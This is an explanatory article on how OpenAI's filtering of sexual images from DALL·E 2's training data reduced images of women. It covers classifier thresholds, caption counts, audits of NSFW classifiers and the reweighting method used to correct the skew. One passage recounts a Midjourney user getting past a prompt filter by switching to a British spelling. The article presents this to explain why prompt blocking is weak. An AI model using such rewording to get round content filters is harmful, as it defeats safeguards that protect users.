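# How filtering sexual images from DALL·E 2's training data reduced images of women

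## What OpenAI filtered and what it found

DALL·E 2 is a text-to-image model, which produces pictures from written descriptions. The American company OpenAI developed it and began previewing it to a small group of users in April 2022. In June, OpenAI published a post on "pre-training mitigations", its name for changes to DALL·E 2's training data. The company had removed violent and sexual images from that data before training, and it reported an unexpected side effect. Models trained on the filtered images sometimes produced more pictures of men and fewer of women than models trained on the full collection. OpenAI traced the shift to the data and corrected for it by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training.

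OpenAI trained DALL·E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. From these, the model learned which kinds of picture go with which words. When a user types a description, called a prompt, the model generates a new image to match it. If the prompt doesn't specify something, such as the sex of "a doctor", the model tends to follow the proportions in its training data. Removing one kind of image from the training data can therefore change how the model draws other kinds.

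### Why OpenAI did not rely on blocking prompts

OpenAI also used the simplest safeguard against generating pornography, which is to refuse requests for it. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* product page, the system rejected prompts and uploaded images that its filters flagged, and the company used automated and human monitoring. But a model that has learned from explicit images can still draw them. In its June post, OpenAI warned that such a model would do so on request, and perhaps also by accident when the prompt looked harmless. A prompt filter cannot prevent these accidents because the prompt contains nothing to flag.

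Users can also reword a request. The Intercept's *AI Art Sites Censor Prompts About Abortion* (2023) describes a user of Midjourney, a rival image generator, who got no picture for "gynecological exam", switched to the British spelling "gynaecological", and received images of nudity and bodily injury. Harmless requests can also be blocked. DALL·E 2 rejected the reporter's prompt for abortion pills in the style of Matisse. Bill Howe, a researcher at the University of Washington, told The Intercept that locking down prompts produces "tons of false positives and tons of false negatives". He wanted companies to work on the training data instead, although he thought OpenAI's attempt to do so was ham-fisted.

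### How OpenAI built the filter

A data filter is a classifier that a developer uses to remove unwanted images from a training set before training a model. The classifier scores each image, and the developer removes those that score above a chosen threshold. Recall is the share of unwanted images that the classifier flags. Precision is the share of flagged images that are unwanted. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision, because the filter also removes more harmless images.

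OpenAI trained its own classifiers to detect graphic violence and sexual content. It first specified what belonged in each category, then gathered a few hundred positive and negative examples for each. That was a small number for a collection of hundreds of millions of images, so the company added examples through active learning, in which the current classifier helps select the images that people label next.

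OpenAI used one form of active learning to reduce false alarms. It set the threshold so low that the classifier caught nearly every unwanted image it could but also flagged many harmless ones, and people then labelled the flagged images. Because most of these were harmless, the labels taught the classifier what not to flag, and the labellers saw less disturbing material than they otherwise would have. The procedure cannot find the unwanted images that the classifier misses, because people look only at the images it flags.

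To find those, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of the classifier, each on a different part of its labelled images, and tested each version on the part left out. The classifiers tended to mislabel some violent or sexual images as harmless. OpenAI then searched the unlabelled collection for the nearest neighbours of these misses, meaning the images most visually similar to them by a numerical measure, and had people label the results. With the company's computing resources, the active learning step took minutes rather than hours or days.

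The approach came from OpenAI's earlier work on GLIDE, its 2021 image generator and a predecessor of DALL·E 2. *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) gives some details missing from the June post. The researchers looked for violent images by searching their data for words such as "weapon" and "violence" using CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well an image matches a text. They trained a classifier on a few hundred examples each of violent and non-violent images, then repeatedly labelled more of the images it was least certain about and retrained it. They set the threshold so that the classifier missed less than 1% of violent images, and found no misses in a separate batch of 1,024 images. That result is weak evidence for a rare category. If the batch was drawn at random and one image in a hundred was violent, it contained only about ten violent images. OpenAI gave no comparable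 error rates for the DALL·E 2 filters.

Finally, OpenAI ran the finished classifiers over the whole dataset, with a threshold that favoured recall over precision. For illustration, suppose 1,000 out of 100,000 images are explicit. A strict threshold might remove 800 of them along with 200 harmless images, for a recall of 80% and a precision of 80%. A looser one might remove 990 explicit images and 4,010 harmless ones, which raises recall to 99% but lowers precision to about 20% and removes 5% of the dataset.

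The real filters also removed roughly 5% of the images, which is at least ten million in a dataset of hundreds of millions. OpenAI acknowledged that most of the removed images did not violate its content policy. It accepted this loss because a developer can teach a model something new later by training it on more data, whereas making a model forget what it has learned is much harder. This is a sensible argument about how many harmless images to give up, but it does not address which ones the filters remove, and the loss is not neutral if those images show women more often than men.

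### The comparison of two GLIDE models

To check the filters, OpenAI trained two GLIDE models with the same settings, an unfiltered model on all the data and a filtered model on what remained after filtering. The filtered model generally produced less explicit and less graphic content when asked for it. According to OpenAI's caption for one pair of results, reproduced in Bouchard's *How OpenAI Reduces risks for DALL·E 2*, the filtered model "almost never produces images of guns" for the prompt "military protest".

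The side effect appeared with prompts unrelated to sex or violence. Given "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, while the filtered model drew men almost exclusively. OpenAI attributed most of the unfiltered model's imbalance to its training data. The company tried to correct only filter-induced bias, meaning the imbalance that filtering added. Its stated aim was to keep the filtered model from being more biased than the unfiltered one, a much weaker goal than making it balanced.

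The comparison is only suggestive evidence. OpenAI did not publish counts of generated images by gender for "a ceo" or any other prompt, and did not say how many images it looked at. "Almost exclusively" could mean 90% or 99%. OpenAI described its observations from these samples as anecdotal.

OpenAI ran the published comparison on GLIDE, not on DALL·E 2. GLIDE feeds an encoded version of the prompt straight into the part that draws the image. *A Friendly Face* (2023), a paper on stereotypes in text-to-image systems, explains that DALL·E 2 has an extra stage called the prior, which converts the text into an image embedding, a list of numbers that represents the content of a picture. A decoder then draws the image from that embedding. If a prompt doesn't specify gender, either stage might determine it. The effect probably has the same direction in DALL·E 2 as in GLIDE, since both systems learn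 from the proportions in their data, but its size may differ.

GLIDE (filtered), a small model OpenAI released in 2021, is different from the filtered model in the June 2022 comparison. Nichol and colleagues had removed all images of people from its training data, and it never produced a recognizable human in their tests, so it could not have shown a skew between men and women.

### The count of words in captions

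OpenAI found firmer evidence in the training data. The filters took only images as input, but every image had a caption, so OpenAI could compare how often a handful of keywords, including "parent", "woman" and "kid", appeared in the captions before and after filtering. "Woman" became 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent.

If "woman" and "man" had each appeared in 100 captions before filtering, "woman" would have appeared in 86 afterward and "man" in 94. The share of "woman" among them would have fallen from 50% to just under 48%. OpenAI did not say whether "frequency" means the number of captions with a word or their share of the dataset, which filtering shrank by about 5%, but the balance between the two words is the same either way.

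A change of two percentage points across all captions and a shift from mostly men to almost only men in pictures for "a ceo" can both be right, because those pictures depend chiefly on the far smaller number of training images that show executives. OpenAI gave no figure for those images. The way a model generates images can also enlarge a skew. Nichol and colleagues observed that guidance, a technique that makes pictures fit the prompt more closely but less varied, amplified the biases of GLIDE (filtered). It is unknown whether guidance did so in the 2022 comparison.

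The count also has the weaknesses of any keyword search. It can miss a photograph of a woman captioned only "nurse", "bride" or a name, and it can count a picture of a handbag whose caption includes the word "woman". OpenAI called the measure a proxy. It is still better evidence than the samples, because it covers hundreds of millions of captions and does not depend on which model is trained on them.

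It is unclear how much of the 14% loss came from the sexual filter, because OpenAI compared the dataset before any filtering with the dataset after both filters and published no separate figures for violence and sexual content. The missing guns in the "military protest" pictures suggest that the violence filter affected the model comparison too. The violence filter could have widened or narrowed the gap between the two words. If it mostly removed pictures of men, such as soldiers, the sexual filter alone would have produced a wider gap than 14% against 6%.

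There is still good reason to think that the sexual filter was the main source of the gap. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, a safety document for the successor model, says that images of women were "disproportionately represented in filtered sexual imagery", but gives no figure. Outside researchers cannot calculate one because, as *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) points out, OpenAI never disclosed the training data. That paper has to rely on OpenAI's description and gets the direction of the effect wrong, suggesting that filtering might skew the data towards women.

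### What OpenAI had disclosed in April

The effect was already public before the June post gave figures for it. When OpenAI opened the preview in April 2022, it published a document on the system's dangers. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and failures involving AI, lists the document as *DALL·E 2 Preview - Risks and Limitations*. OpenAI introduced it as a summary of "initial findings on potential risks associated with DALL·E 2" and of measures against them.

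The news site Vox reported in *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) that OpenAI's researchers wanted to remove sexual content from the training data because such content could do disproportionate harm to women. When they tried it, DALL·E 2 generated fewer images of women in general. Vox called this a second kind of harm, erasure, and presented the case as a trade-off between the two. OpenAI used similar language that year, warning that its model could harm groups by "reinforcing stereotypes, erasing or denigrating them", according to The Intercept.

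The Vox article very probably appeared before 18 May 2022, some weeks ahead of the June post. Vox wrote it when about 400 people had access to DALL·E 2, and on 18 May OpenAI announced in its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) that it would start admitting up to 1,000 new users a week.

The two accounts do not match exactly. Vox paraphrased OpenAI's finding, attributing it to the removal of sexual content alone and naming DALL·E 2 as the model that drew fewer women. In June, OpenAI described two GLIDE models and a dataset from which it had also removed violent images. Vox may have used "DALL-E 2" loosely for the whole project, or OpenAI may have seen the effect in more than one model. If Vox paraphrased the cause accurately, its account further supports blaming the sexual filter, though it also gives no figure.

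## Why the filter removed more women than men

OpenAI offered two explanations for the uneven losses and did not test them separately. First, even if a dataset contains as many women as men, it may show the women in sexualised contexts more often, so a filter that made no mistakes would still remove more of them. Second, the filter's classifier may wrongly flag harmless images of women more often than harmless images of men. OpenAI thought this could happen through "implementation or class definition", despite its efforts to prevent it while collecting and checking the labels. In the DALL·E 3 system card of October 2023, OpenAI repeated both explanations and still did not say how much each contributed.

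### How each explanation lowers the keep rate

The keep rate is the share of images of a given kind that passes the filter. It depends on what share of those images is explicit, on the classifier's recall, and on its false positive rate, the share of harmless images it flags.

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 images of women, 100 of them explicit, and 1,000 images of men, 20 of them explicit. A perfect classifier removes exactly those 120 images, so it keeps 90% of the images of women and 98% of the images of men.

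Now suppose only 20 images of each sex are explicit. The classifier flags all of them, but it also flags 80 of the 980 harmless images of women, a false positive rate of about 8%, and no harmless images of men. The filter again keeps 90% of the images of women and 98% of the images of men. Counting captions before and after filtering, as OpenAI did, would give the same result in both cases.

The remedies differ, though. The perfect classifier removed 100 images that the developer wanted to remove, so the developer can restore the balance only by collecting more harmless images of women or giving more weight to those that remain. With the faulty classifier, the developer can retrain it or change its definition of sexual content, and put the 80 images back. Giving more weight to the remaining images would also correct the numbers, but it wouldn't restore the lost variety. If the filter has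 removed every photograph of a woman breastfeeding, counting other pictures of women twice won't teach the model what breastfeeding looks like.

OpenAI could have separated the explanations by having people label a sample of the removed images for gender and sexual content, but it published no such breakdown. It did say that most of the removed images were harmless, which makes false alarms a plausible cause but does not settle the matter. If explicit images made up half of the 14% loss in "woman" captions and none of the 6% loss in "man" captions, they would account for seven of the eight points between the two figures. If they instead made up one point of each loss, false alarms would account for the whole gap. Most of the removed images would be harmless in either case.

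### Sexualised images of women in web data

For the data explanation, OpenAI's 2023 system card cites an audit of a different dataset, LAION-400M. The nonprofit LAION released this collection of about 414 million captioned web images in 2021, partly as an open substitute for the private data used to train OpenAI's models. The audit, *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021), examined the collection in two ways.

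The researchers first typed ordinary words into a search portal for the dataset. "Asian", "Latina", "Aunty", "Abuela" (Spanish for grandmother), "big" and "small" all returned images from pornographic websites. But the portal used CLIP to match words with images, and CLIP is itself biased, so the results might have reflected the search tool more than the data.

The researchers therefore downloaded the captions and web addresses of all the images. Among images whose captions contained a given search term, they counted those with any of seven words, including "porn", "sex", "adult" and "hot", in the caption or address. They found such words for 34.1% of the 34,516 matches for "Desi" (a word for South Asian people and culture), 28.2% of the 37,769 for "Latina" and 16.4% of the 16,766 for "Nun". LAION had put the share of NSFW images in the whole dataset below 1%.

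These figures are rough because "hot" and "adult" occur in many innocent captions. If the search also matched parts of words, it would have counted every caption containing "photo" or "hotel" as a match for "hot". LAION's automatic labeling classified only 164 of the 11,782 suspect "Desi" images as NSFW and 9,327 as unlikely to be NSFW. Birhane and colleagues took this as a sign that the labels were unreliable, but an inflated keyword count could explain some of the disagreement.

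A bigger problem for OpenAI's hypothesis is that the audit has no matching count for men. It gives no percentage for "Latino", "monk" or "man", and the three terms it does count had already returned pornography in the portal. Captions of explicit images often included "daddy", as well as "mom", "sister" and "nun". The audit is good evidence that web data associates ordinary words for women with pornography, especially for women of some ethnic groups, but it can't show how much more often women than men appear in explicit images, which is the number needed to predict a filter's effect.

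### False alarms on harmless photographs

Researchers can test the classifier explanation more directly by running classifiers on photographs that contain nothing explicit, since every flag is then an error. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, did this with three NSFW classifiers:

- NSFW-CNN is an image-recognition network that learned from images scraped from the web. It flags an image if its score for pornography exceeds 0.7.
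- CLIP-classifier, which LAION supplied with a later dataset, is a small network on top of CLIP, trained on about 242,000 images. Stability AI later used LAION's classifier to filter the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0.
- CLIP-distance needs no training of its own. It flags an image that CLIP places close enough to any of 17 undisclosed concepts. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses it to check finished pictures.

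The photographs came from GCC, a Google collection of captioned web images, and MSCOCO, a Microsoft collection of images with labelled objects. Annotators had already recorded the perceived gender of the people in them. The researchers used only images in which everyone had the same perceived gender, about 11,000 from each collection. The false positive rates were:

| Classifier | GCC, women | GCC, men | MSCOCO, women | MSCOCO, men |
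|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| CLIP-classifier (LAION) | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| CLIP-distance | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

LAION's classifier wrongly flagged 18.5% of the GCC images of women and 0.7% of the images of men, a 28-fold difference. On MSCOCO, CLIP-distance flagged images of women and men at almost the same rate. The size of the bias therefore depends heavily on both the classifier and the images.

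Most of the wrongly flagged women were doing ordinary things such as eating, playing sport or posing for a camera. To find out what set off LAION's classifier, Leu and colleagues covered random parts of the images and measured how its score changed. Faces mattered most, particularly women's. In one picture the score depended on a woman's face, although a man beside her was showing much more skin. The classifiers flagged few men, and many of those looked feminine or gender-nonconforming. The classifiers seem to have partly learned to treat femininity as a sign of sexual content.

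Some of the gap may still come from the photographs themselves. GCC's collection method was more lenient than MSCOCO's, so it may contain more harmless but suggestive pictures, such as swimwear advertisements. If more of these show women, even a classifier that judged both sexes alike would make more errors on women. Age could also matter, since LAION's classifier flagged 12.3% of images of people aged 15 to 29 but only 3.5% of those aged 30 to 64, and the audit does not break down the gender gap by age. The researchers also did not measure recall, because they lacked a reliable set of explicit images and had ethical objections to downloading one. A filter that missed more explicit images of men than of women would also skew the data.

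Two of the three classifiers tested in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) also wrongly flagged female figures in artistic nudes significantly more often than male ones. In *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023), Stable Diffusion's safety checker flagged 36 of 4,614 generated images, but the researchers could not tell whether the model produced more sexual images from captions about women or the checker was more likely to flag images of women.

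A classifier can also treat women and men differently because its definition of sexual content does, which is presumably what OpenAI meant by bias from "class definition". Instagram, for example, allows photographs of male nipples but requires women to cover theirs. A classifier that learned this rule would flag a photograph of a topless woman but not one of a topless man, and a test based on the same rule would count both decisions as correct.

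The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023) describes a test of Microsoft's image-moderation tool on photos of one of its reporters. The tool's confidence that the picture was "racy" was below 22% when he posed bare-chested and rose to 97% when he put on a bra. This was an informal test of one man, and Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer told The Guardian that initial results did not suggest more false positives for women.

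Classifiers are not always stricter on women. In *Architecture Matters* (April 2026), Zawadzka and Głomb compared NSFW classifiers with vision-language models, which can give written reasons for their decisions. On annotated images from GCC, which Leu and colleagues had also used, two of the models were stricter on images of men, and two removed more images of women. Models that gave reasons did not consistently reduce the bias.

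None of these tests included OpenAI's classifier. They make it quite likely that a sexual-content filter from 2022 would have flagged too many harmless images of women, but they can't show that OpenAI's did, or by how much. OpenAI worked to reduce false alarms during active learning, which might have narrowed the gap, but it then chose a threshold that allowed many of them. Both explanations are probably partly right.

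### Whether the lost images explain the CEO pictures

Neither explanation accounts for the size of the change in OpenAI's best-known example, the prompt "a ceo", which went from producing mostly men to almost only men. If "woman" and "man" had been equally common in the captions, cutting them by 14% and 6% would have lowered the share of "woman" only from 50% to 47.8% (86/180).

The drop is still small when women start out as a smaller share of the images. If women appeared in 20% of the training images of chief executives, the same cuts would leave 17.2 images of women for every 75.2 of men, or 18.6%. Even cuts at the error rates of LAION's classifier on GCC, 18.5% for women and 0.7% for men, would only bring the share down to 17%. A model whose output closely matched its training data would produce almost as many images of female executives after filtering as before.

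One possible reason for the larger change is that the filter removed far more than 14% of the pictures of female executives. Business portraits show close-up faces and people posing for the camera, and both appeared in the false alarms that Leu and colleagues found. But to reduce women from 20% of the executives to 2%, with men still losing 6%, the filter would have to remove about 92% of the images of female executives. To reduce them to 10%, it would have to remove about 58%.

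The model may also have amplified a small change in the data. Models often seem to exaggerate the skews they learn. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023), Stable Diffusion's pictures of 62 occupations were on average 12.57 percentage points further from an even split between men and women than training images whose captions named the same occupation. The paper found that much of this apparent exaggeration comes from an unfair comparison.

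However, the training captions differed from the prompts. More than half the captions mentioned gender, and they did so more often when that gender was unusual for the job. Captions mentioned gender in 68% of the training examples of female mechanics but only 30% of those of male mechanics. A prompt for "a mechanic" resembles the captions that leave gender out, and the pictures with those captions show fewer women. When Seshadri and colleagues compared the generated pictures only with training pictures whose captions resembled the prompts and did not mention gender, the apparent amplification fell to 4.35 points. When they used the training captions themselves as prompts, it fell to 0.68 points.

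This mismatch can't by itself explain OpenAI's result, because both GLIDE models received the same prompt. But it makes it more important that the caption count misses women whose captions don't mention gender, because those captions probably have the most influence on pictures for "a ceo".

Real amplification has a similar problem as an explanation. Guidance made the biases of GLIDE (filtered) worse, but it would presumably affect the unfiltered model too. The model would have to be extremely sensitive to small differences to turn a shift of one or two points in the data into a change from mostly men to almost only men.

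Evidence from other models suggests that a skew in the training data usually carries over more regularly. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the perceived gender of nearly 200 million people in that dataset and measured how often women appeared with each of more than 2,000 social categories, such as "sailor" or "client". A straight-line fit to these figures explained about 64% of the variation in how often two early versions of Stable Diffusion generated images of women for those categories. The remaining variation is large enough that the results for a single prompt, such as "a ceo", could differ greatly from the training data. Girrbach and colleagues attribute this variation to more complicated effects of the data or to amplification by the model.

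The simplest possibility is that OpenAI looked at too few pictures. If both GLIDE models drew a woman 20% of the time, at least eight of the pictures in a grid of nine would show men about 44% of the time, so by chance one model could easily seem to draw mostly men and the other almost only men. Such a difference would be very unlikely with a few hundred pictures from each model, but OpenAI did not say how many it generated.

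The share of women in the generated images also depends on the wording of the prompt. Seshadri and colleagues found that "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women. OpenAI presented "a ceo" as an example of amplified bias, not as a typical prompt. People who search many prompts for a difference tend to find the prompts where it is largest, so the change for an average prompt was probably smaller and closer to what the caption counts would predict.

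## How reweighting corrected the data

OpenAI corrected the skew by reweighting the images that were left, without first finding out how much each of its two explanations contributed.

OpenAI explained reweighting with an imaginary dataset of half cats and half dogs, and a filter that removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. If there were 100 pictures of each, 50 cats and 25 dogs would remain. Cats would then make up two thirds of the data, and a model trained on it would probably draw more cats than dogs. Reweighting corrects this by doubling the training loss of every dog picture. The loss measures how badly the model does on an image, and training adjusts the model to reduce the total loss. Doubling an image's loss has roughly the same effect as putting the image in the dataset twice, so the 25 dogs count as 50.

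In a real dataset, the developer doesn't know in advance which kinds of image the filter removed most often, so OpenAI needed a way to calculate a weight for every image without choosing the categories by hand.

### How a classifier supplies the weights

OpenAI adapted a method that Choi, Grover and colleagues described in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision* (2020). The researchers started with a large biased dataset and a smaller reference dataset that had the balance they wanted. They trained a classifier to tell which dataset an image came from, then used its probabilities to weight the biased images. Kinds of images that were common in the reference dataset but rare in the biased one got weights above 1. The method didn't require labels for gender or any other trait.

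In one test, women made up 90% of the faces in the biased dataset and half of those in the reference dataset. Of 100 faces sampled from the model trained with the weights, a gender classifier labeled 52 as women and 48 as men. Across several sizes of reference dataset, training with the weights brought the model's gender balance an average of 49.3% closer to the reference than training with equal weights did.

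In OpenAI's version, the filtered dataset is the biased one and the complete, unfiltered dataset is the reference. The classifier sees equal numbers of images from both and estimates P(unfiltered | image), the probability that an image came from the unfiltered dataset. The image's weight is then

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image).

If the first probability is 0.8, the second is 0.2 and the weight is 4. Every image in the filtered dataset is also in the unfiltered one, so the classifier can only learn that some kinds of image are rarer after filtering.

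The weight therefore depends on how much of each kind the filter removed. Let k(x) be the keep rate for images like x, and K the keep rate for the whole dataset. If the unfiltered dataset has N images, of which n are like x, their share is n/N. After filtering, k(x)·n such images remain out of K·N, so their share is k(x)·n / (K·N). Because the classifier sees equally many images from each dataset, the ratio of its two probabilities should equal the ratio of these shares:

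weight = (n/N) ÷ (k(x)·n / (K·N)) = K / k(x).

OpenAI's filters removed about 5% of the data, so K is 0.95. A weight of 4 means that k(x) is 0.95/4, or about 0.24, so the filters removed about 76% of similar images. Other probabilities translate as follows:

| Probability that the image is from the unfiltered dataset | Weight | Similar images removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.95 | none |
| 0.50 | 1 | 5% |
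| 0.67 | 2 | 53% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 76% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 89% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 95% |

For the cats and dogs, K is 75/200, or 0.375, which gives each cat a weight of 0.75 and each dog a weight of 1.5. A dog still counts twice as much as a cat, but the weights now average 1.

Correcting the overall balance between women and men takes much smaller weights than these. Filtering reduced the caption counts by 14% for "woman" and 6% for "man", so an image captioned "woman" needs on average about 9% more weight than one captioned "man" (0.94/0.86).

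### Why the classifier has to be weak

Reweighting corrects nothing if the classifier is too good at telling the datasets apart. Suppose the classifier has learned the filters' exact rule. It then identifies every removed image as coming from the unfiltered dataset, but those images aren't used in training. The remaining images all appear in both datasets, so the classifier gives each of them the same weight, 0.95. In the formula, the group of "images like x" now contains only x itself, which the filters kept.

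A classifier that can't distinguish the datasets is equally useless, because it gives every image a weight of 1. A useful classifier recognises broad categories, such as close-up portraits of women, and estimates how much of each is missing. OpenAI wanted its classifier to be "smoother than our original data filters" and unable to predict with certainty whether the filters would remove any particular image.

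OpenAI used a linear probe on a small CLIP model. CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on 400 million captioned images, turns an image into a list of numbers called features. A linear probe multiplies each feature by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Training the probe changes only these coefficients, not CLIP. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) had tested CLIP with linear classifiers because their "limited flexibility" made weaknesses in the features easier to see. The same limitation made it harder for OpenAI's probe to copy the filters.

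Later experiments show how an overconfident classifier can spoil the correction. *Training Unbiased Diffusion Models From Biased Dataset* (Kim, Na and colleagues, 2024) applied the 2020 method to diffusion models, which include GLIDE and produce images by gradually removing noise. In a collection of faces that was 80% female, the classifier gave more than three quarters of the biased images a weight below 0.01, so the model learned almost nothing from them.

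In another test, women without black hair made up 46.5% of the biased data, and the target was 25%. They made up 42.8% of the generated faces after ordinary training and 34.6% after training with the weights. Kim and colleagues lowered the figure to 31.0% with their own method, which adds noise to the images before comparing the datasets. The noise makes the datasets harder to tell apart and the estimated weights more accurate.

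OpenAI had an easier problem because its two datasets were 95% identical, which means no correct weight is below 0.95. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (Choi, Liao and Ermon, 2021) says that estimates of this kind go badly wrong when two datasets barely overlap, since a classifier can then separate them almost perfectly and nothing keeps its probabilities from becoming extreme.

Very high weights are still risky because a small error in the probability changes the weight a lot. Raising the probability from 0.90 to 0.95, for example, more than doubles the weight. Choi, Grover and colleagues advise checking that the probabilities are calibrated, so that, for example, about 80% of the images given a probability of 0.8 come from the reference dataset. OpenAI did not report such a check.

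### Results after reweighting

OpenAI tested the weights by using them to fine-tune the filtered GLIDE model. On the prompts where OpenAI had earlier noticed a bias, the model's pictures became much more like those of the unfiltered model. OpenAI again gave no counts. If chance had exaggerated the original difference, a fresh set of pictures would have shown a smaller difference even without the weights.

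The second test repeated the caption count, but OpenAI counted each keyword by the weight of its image, so a picture captioned "woman" with a weight of 1.2 added 1.2 to the total. The reductions of 14% and 6% shrank to 1% and –1% (a slight increase). The changes also became smaller for most of the other keywords OpenAI checked, though it did not name the exceptions.

OpenAI's sentence about these figures lists "man" before "woman" but mistakenly gives the earlier decrease for "woman" (14%) before the one for "man" (6%). The new figures probably follow the same order as the old ones, so "woman" ended up 1% less frequent than in the unfiltered data and "man" 1% more frequent. If the two words were equally common at first, reweighting raised the share of "woman" among them from 47.8% to 49.5%. If the new figures follow the order of the words instead, the share rose to 50.5%. Either way, the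 gap between the two changes fell from eight percentage points to two.

OpenAI probably used "frequency" to mean a word's share of the dataset rather than its count, because the changes it reported after reweighting were close to zero. Correct weights average 1, so the 95% of images that remain have a total weight equal to 95% of the original number. Unless OpenAI rescaled the weights, even a perfect correction would leave the weighted count of every word 5% lower than before filtering, while its share would be unchanged. If the original 14% and 6% were also changes in share, the filters removed about 18% of the images captioned "woman" and 11% of those captioned "man".

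The caption count is a fairly good test of the weights, because the probe had seen only images, not captions. But it can't show what a model trained with those weights will generate. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) found that, in diffusion models, some settings used when generating images amplify a bias and others reduce it, so balanced training data doesn't guarantee balanced images. OpenAI said it reweighted DALL·E 2's training data, but it published no comparison of DALL·E 2 with and without the weights, and no count of women and men in the images generated by any reweighted model.

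### What the weights cannot restore

Even a perfect correction only restores the balance of the unfiltered data, which was all that OpenAI aimed for. If women appeared in 20% of the pictures of chief executives before filtering, a perfect correction would return their share to 20%. This is because OpenAI chose the unfiltered data as its reference dataset. The same method moves a model towards equality when the reference is balanced, as in the 2020 experiments.

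As the breastfeeding example showed, reweighting also can't bring back a kind of image that the filters removed completely. Survey researchers face the same limit when they use the same kind of calculation to give more weight to people from groups that seldom respond. *balance* (Sarig, Galili and Eilat, 2023), a guide to Meta's software for this purpose, points out that a survey of people in the United States can't be made to represent Canada, however much is known about the respondents.

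A caption count can hide such a loss. Suppose a dataset has 100 pictures of women, and the filter removes all 20 that show women at the beach. If the probe treats pictures of women as a single category, it gives each of the remaining 80 about 1.25 times its normal weight, and the weighted count for "woman" returns to about 100. To preserve such pictures, a developer has to filter less strictly, as OpenAI later did for DALL·E 3.

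The same problem could affect the pictures for "a ceo". If the filter had cut women from 20% to 10% of the executives in the training data, and the probe gave these women only the 9% extra weight that women need on average, their share would rise to 10.8%. To restore the original 20%, the probe would have to detect that female executives in particular were missing.

Where the weights are large, the model also relies heavily on a few images. Statisticians measure the cost with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted observations that would give an equally precise average. The usual formula, for weights w, is

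effective sample size = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²).

If 90 images have a weight of 1 and ten have a weight of 4, the sum of the weights is 130 and the sum of their squares is 250. The effective sample size is 130²/250, or about 68, so the 100 images give almost a third less precision than they would with equal weights. Correcting the 9% difference between women and men would reduce precision very little. The loss matters for kinds of image that the filters nearly eliminated.

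The formula understates the problem in one respect, because it doesn't account for what the images show. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) notes that a sample of one item repeated many times gets a perfect score if the weights are equal. In the 2020 experiments, weighting evened out the numbers of women and men, but the generated faces varied less in other ways, because the model had learned the underrepresented group from fewer examples.

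Repetition can also lead a model to copy its training images. OpenAI found that earlier versions of DALL·E 2 sometimes reproduced images that had many near-duplicates in the data, and it removed almost a quarter of the dataset to prevent this. A weight of 4 has much the same effect as adding three more copies of an image. OpenAI did not say whether the model copied heavily weighted images more often. It also did not say whether it capped the weights, as survey researchers commonly do as a precaution.

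### Whether reweighting weakened the filter

Reweighting gives the largest weights to the images that most resemble those the filters removed. Many of these are harmless, such as swimwear photographs, and reweighting is partly meant to restore their influence. But explicit images that the filters missed also get high weights.

In principle, reweighting could fully undo the filtering. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 images are explicit, and that the filters remove 990 of them and 5% of the dataset overall. If the probe can distinguish explicit images from others, each of the ten that remain gets a weight of 95, which is the overall keep rate of 0.95 divided by the explicit images' keep rate of 0.01. Together they then count as 950 images out of 95,000, or 1% of the data, the same share as before filtering. OpenAI's probe may have been too coarse to do this, but LAION also built its NSFW classifier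 on CLIP's features, so those features do contain information about sexual content.

An experiment in *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of the possible effect. The researchers trained the same image generator on several versions of a dataset of about eight million synthetic images. In the original version, 1.2% of the images were unsafe, a label that covered nudity and sexual content as well as violence, weapons and other categories. In another version, the researchers duplicated the unsafe images until they made up 5% of the data, so each appeared about four times on average. The share of unsafe pictures the generator produced rose from 20.6% to 25.5% in a test where nine out of ten prompts were meant to elicit them, but stayed at about 1% with harmless prompts.

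If OpenAI's weights had a similar effect, it would probably have appeared mainly when users asked for explicit pictures. The effect would also have been smaller if, as seems likely, far fewer than 1.2% of the images that passed OpenAI's filters were explicit. Fine-tuning might have had a separate effect, since Friedrich and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on entirely safe images made their models produce more unsafe ones. OpenAI could have settled this by repeating its earlier test for explicit content on the reweighted model, but it reported no such result.

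## What later models and other filters show

OpenAI intended reweighting only to return DALL·E 2 to the balance of its unfiltered data. In July 2022, a month after its post on the filters, the company announced a technique with a broader aim: to make DALL·E's pictures of people "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". The technique applied when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter".

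OpenAI applied the technique "at the system level", which suggests that it altered requests or results rather than the trained model, but the company didn't explain how it worked. The only figure it gave came from an internal evaluation, in which users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. If the share of such answers grew twelvefold, it started at no more than 8.3% (1/12), but it could have risen from 2% to 24% or from 8% to 96%. The figure also doesn't measure how many women appeared, since users could have called a set of pictures diverse because it showed men of several races.

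The change also made the filter's effect harder for people outside OpenAI to study. If DALL·E drew a female executive after July 2022, they couldn't tell whether the training data, the weights or the new technique was responsible.

### Looser filters for DALL·E 3

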